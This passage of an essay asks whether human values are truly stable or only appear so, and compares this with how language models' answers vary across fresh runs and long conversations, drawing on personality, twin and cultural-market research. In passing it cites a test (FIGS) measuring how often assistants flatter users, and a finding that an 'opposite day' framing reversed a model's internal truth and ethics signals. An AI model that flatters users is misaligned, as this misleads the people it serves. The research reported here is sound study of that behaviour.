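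Vaisey and Kiley conclude that most of these attitudes settle before adulthood. A settled urn and a coin with a fixed bias would both give this result. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the colours drawn keep varying around a fixed level. The surveys begin after the draws that matter most, so they can't show where else a person's attitudes might have settled. Vaisey and Kiley also warn that the fixed part includes lasting quirks of measurement, such as one person's habit of reading a question in an unusual way.

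Whether a study finds lasting change also depends on how sensitive its test is and how long it follows people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measured the size of changes instead of only testing whether they occurred. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within people was common but generally small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. If luck decides whom someone marries or which job she gets, such changes would add to the spread across re-runs of her life, even in adulthood.

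### Steady averages of changeable moments

Personality research has a similar puzzle, because people behave very differently from one hour to the next and yet seem to have lasting characters. The psychologist William Fleeson treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states, so an extravert is someone who is outgoing more often than other people, though not always. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* explains that in this theory a state has the same content as the trait but lasts a shorter time.

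*How Stable, Really?* reports that when Fleeson and Gallagher collected many ratings of how people had behaved in the previous half hour, one person's ratings varied more over time than people differed from one another. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites other work in which differences between people accounted for only 18 to 33% of the variance in personality states.

People's averages are nevertheless very steady. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average levels of neurotic, extraverted or open experiences in one week correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with their averages the next week. Averaging alone can produce correlations this high. If 25% of the variance lies between people and the rest is independent from moment to moment, people's averages over two separate sets of 50 moments correlate at 0.94.

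This is like a biased coin, which is unpredictable at each toss but regular in the long run. But much of the momentary variation comes from the situation rather than from noise. A woman who is louder at a party than in a library would be louder at the party in every re-run. Steady averages also don't show that the spread across re-runs is small, because an urn that has settled has a steady average too, and it could settle on a different one in another run.

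Moral traits may vary less than others. In *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, 199 people rated their own conduct each day, and honesty and kindness fluctuated less within a person than leadership and teamwork did. This may be partly because people don't get a chance to lead every day, and partly because they are reluctant to report being dishonest.

### Identical twins and parallel music charts

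Identical twins are the nearest thing to starting the same person twice. They have nearly the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, so lasting differences between them give some idea of how differently one person might have turned out.

Raw differences between twins overstate how much their values differ, because questionnaires are noisy. On a questionnaire as noisy as the Dutch one seems to be, twins with identical values would correlate at only 0.55. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.45 between twins. Dividing by 0.55 gives 0.82, so only 18% of the lasting variance would lie within pairs. If the 0.45 came from a better questionnaire, with an immediate retest correlation of 0.85, the corrected figure would be 0.53, and nearly half of the lasting variance would lie within pairs. Depending on the questionnaire's noise, the same twin correlation can therefore be evidence that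 a person's values would vary little across possible lives or that they could easily have turned out differently. Twin researchers often report the share of variance due to experiences that twins don't have in common, but that share includes noise unless they correct for it.

Twins also influence each other. Some imitate their twin and others try hard to be different, but a person in a re-run would have no twin to imitate or differ from. Twins also meet different teachers, friends and illnesses. These chance differences should count if the re-run restarts the world as well as the person, but much of their effect should not count if only the person starts again and the world around her stays as it was.

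Researchers have run several versions of the same world, but for groups rather than individuals. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they had not heard before. Some participants could not see what others had chosen. The rest belonged to one of several parallel markets and could see the earlier choices made in their own market.

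When participants could influence one another more strongly, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 participants of quite different backgrounds and tastes, and got similar results.

Some of the hits differed between these markets, so someone who saw only one market could easily have mistaken its hits for the public's settled taste. The markets resemble an urn in which the better songs start with more balls, so chance decides much of the outcome but not all of it.

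The effect may not be as large in individuals, though. Each market had different people in it, and they influenced one another through choices shown on a screen. A person influences herself through memory and habit, and in the experiments on choice and preference, choosing something made people like it only slightly more. But people take many of their values from the groups they grow up in. If those groups could have settled on other values, their members could have too, even if their own past choices have little effect on them.

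This evidence suggests that people's broad priorities probably are steady and don't just look that way. It doesn't show how different those priorities could have been if a person's life had gone differently. The music markets and the influence of upbringing make some variation plausible, but nobody has measured it for one person's values.

### Is it an artifact if memory produces it?

One reply to the argument is that remembering and standing by a decision is part of having a value. If a woman resolves on Monday to stop eating meat and by Thursday has forgotten that she ever cared, then on this view she had no stable value, rather than a stable one she failed to remember. It therefore makes little sense to ask how stable people's values would be without memory, because having values requires it.

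The reply is right about steadiness, because the stability is real and other people can rely on it. If we want to know whether someone will keep a promise, it doesn't matter that she keeps it because she remembers making it, or that in some other re-run she would never have made it.

But this reply does not make every repeated answer a sign of commitment, since a participant may tick the same box as last week just to save effort. Nor does it reduce how much a person's values would vary if their life were re-run. A devout woman can be unshakeable in her faith and still accept that with other parents she would have been just as devout in another religion. Her stability is real, but it doesn't show that she was bound to end up with these values.

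Anyone who accepts this reply for people should also accept it for language models. If memory is part of having values, a fair test of a model's values has to give the model memory too.

### A conversation as a model's trajectory

A model in a fresh run answers without a past, which no person does. One long conversation, in which the model's earlier answers stay in the text, may therefore be a fairer comparison for a stretch of someone's life than many fresh runs.

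A model's earlier answers influence its later ones. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as yes and once as no, and measured the probability of a yes to the second question. That probability shifted with the first answer, although nothing in the prompt asked for consistency.

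Unlike in the urn, the influence didn't always work towards agreement. Armstrong pushed the models' internal activity in the direction that a yes produces. In three models without assistant training, this made a yes to the next question less likely for 0 to 21% of questions, compared with 14 to 49% in the tuned versions of those models and 96% in one later model. A past answer in the text is therefore not the same as a commitment to it. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, so an experimenter can study the same model with and without most of this influence, which nobody can do with a person.

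Over a whole conversation, the influence may not push answers in one direction. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered healthcare questions both in one continuous chat and in separate prompts. Some answers were higher in the continuous chat and others were lower, and no model showed a consistent pattern across all questions.

Fresh runs can make a model look steadier than it is in conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a questionnaire in 50 independent runs. For five of the six models, the standard deviation of the scores averaged only 2 to 4% of the mean. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 scores were identical. But when the models first had a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, the scores of four out of five models rose as the conversation went on. This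 is a shared trend, like people's growing attachment to tradition with age, and fresh runs alone would not have shown it.

Whole conversations can also diverge. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether assistants tell users what they want to hear, ran the same scenarios several times. Only 2% of pairs of conversations were essentially the same. In many others, different facts came up or the user asked for different things. In 38% of the pairs examined for flattery and 24% of those examined on the test's other scale, the assistant's conduct differed in a way that mattered. Because the user's side varied too, rerunning a scenario is closer to restarting a person along with her world than to restarting her alone.

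Whether conversations behave more like coins or like urns is something researchers can check. If each answer is an independent toss, the spread between conversations should stay the same as they get longer. If early answers feed on themselves, it should grow and then level off. The scores of models without an assigned character in *Stable Personas* (2026), mostly from 20 conversations per model, allow a rough test:

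| Standard deviation of self-reported scores across conversations | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.35 | 1.79 | 2.50 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.89 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek | 3.09 | 4.73 | 4.57 |
| Gemini | 4.22 | 4.32 | 4.12 |
| GPT OSS | 4.63 | 1.62 | 1.15 |

The spread grew for Claude, GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek, barely changed for Gemini and shrank for GPT OSS. With 20 conversations, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 16%, so the increase for DeepSeek could be due to chance. Conversations with some models may drift apart, as runs of an urn do, while conversations with others become more alike.

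A finer method is to restart a run from many points along the way. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled the rest of a text from each successive token and found that the likely outcome sometimes changed abruptly at a single token. The human equivalent would be restarting a woman's life from each of her birthdays to see in which year her values stopped depending on luck.

A model can also change a lot over a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a model that was told it was opposite day. An internal measure that had separated true answers from false ones reversed, and so did one for ethics. People play along with such games too, so this may not be a change of values. But a person still has a life outside the game, while the model has only the conversation and what it learned in training.

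### Who has argued about models, and which re-runs count

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) argues for the usual view that human personality is stable because it rests on an inner psychological structure, whereas a model's personality is a shifting distribution that depends on the input. Fleeson's account weakens this contrast because it describes human traits as distributions too.

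*Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters and real people, and compared the characters' values after conversations on different topics. All the models were less stable than people, even though the researchers thought the comparison favoured the models. Newer models may do better. The human benchmark is also open to the single-life argument, because people carry their memories from one test to the next.

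Some philosophers would question whether separate runs belong to one individual. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which thing, if any, has the mind-like states that people attribute to a language model. One of their three strongest candidates is the model as it runs in a single conversation. David Chalmers holds a similar view, in which the individual survives even if the company switches to another model halfway through the conversation. On either view, two fresh runs are two individuals, so a difference between them is no more inconsistent than a difference between twins. If runs are individuals, they are an unusually uniform population. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs mostly gave the same answer and varied only a fraction as much as different people did.

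Jonathan Birch disagrees, arguing that little connects one step of a conversation to the next apart from the transcript, and that the character people seem to be talking to is an illusion. If so, a conversation is not much like a life. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also passes forward a great deal of internal information. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions. But they are asking where a mind might be, and they don't argue that human values only look stable.

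*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests several ways for a model to think of itself, including one in which a replay of the same context is a different individual. *The Artificial Self* suggests that there are probably many stable self-models an AI could settle into, which is the same pattern as the urn's.

But the spread is the same however we define an individual. If 14 of 100 fresh runs choose patient B for the kidney, that count doesn't depend on whether we treat the runs as one chooser or a hundred. Someone who opens a new chat for every question needs to know the spread across fresh runs, while someone who relies on one agent for weeks needs to know how that agent changes over that time.

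Neither comparison covers the model's equivalent of a childhood, because most of what shapes a model's answers happens in training. Fresh runs are like restarting an adult from this morning. To restart a model from childhood, a company would have to train it again from the beginning, with different random starting weights and the training texts in a different order, and then compare the values of the finished models. Users normally see the result of only one such training run, so in this sense they have also seen only one life of the model.
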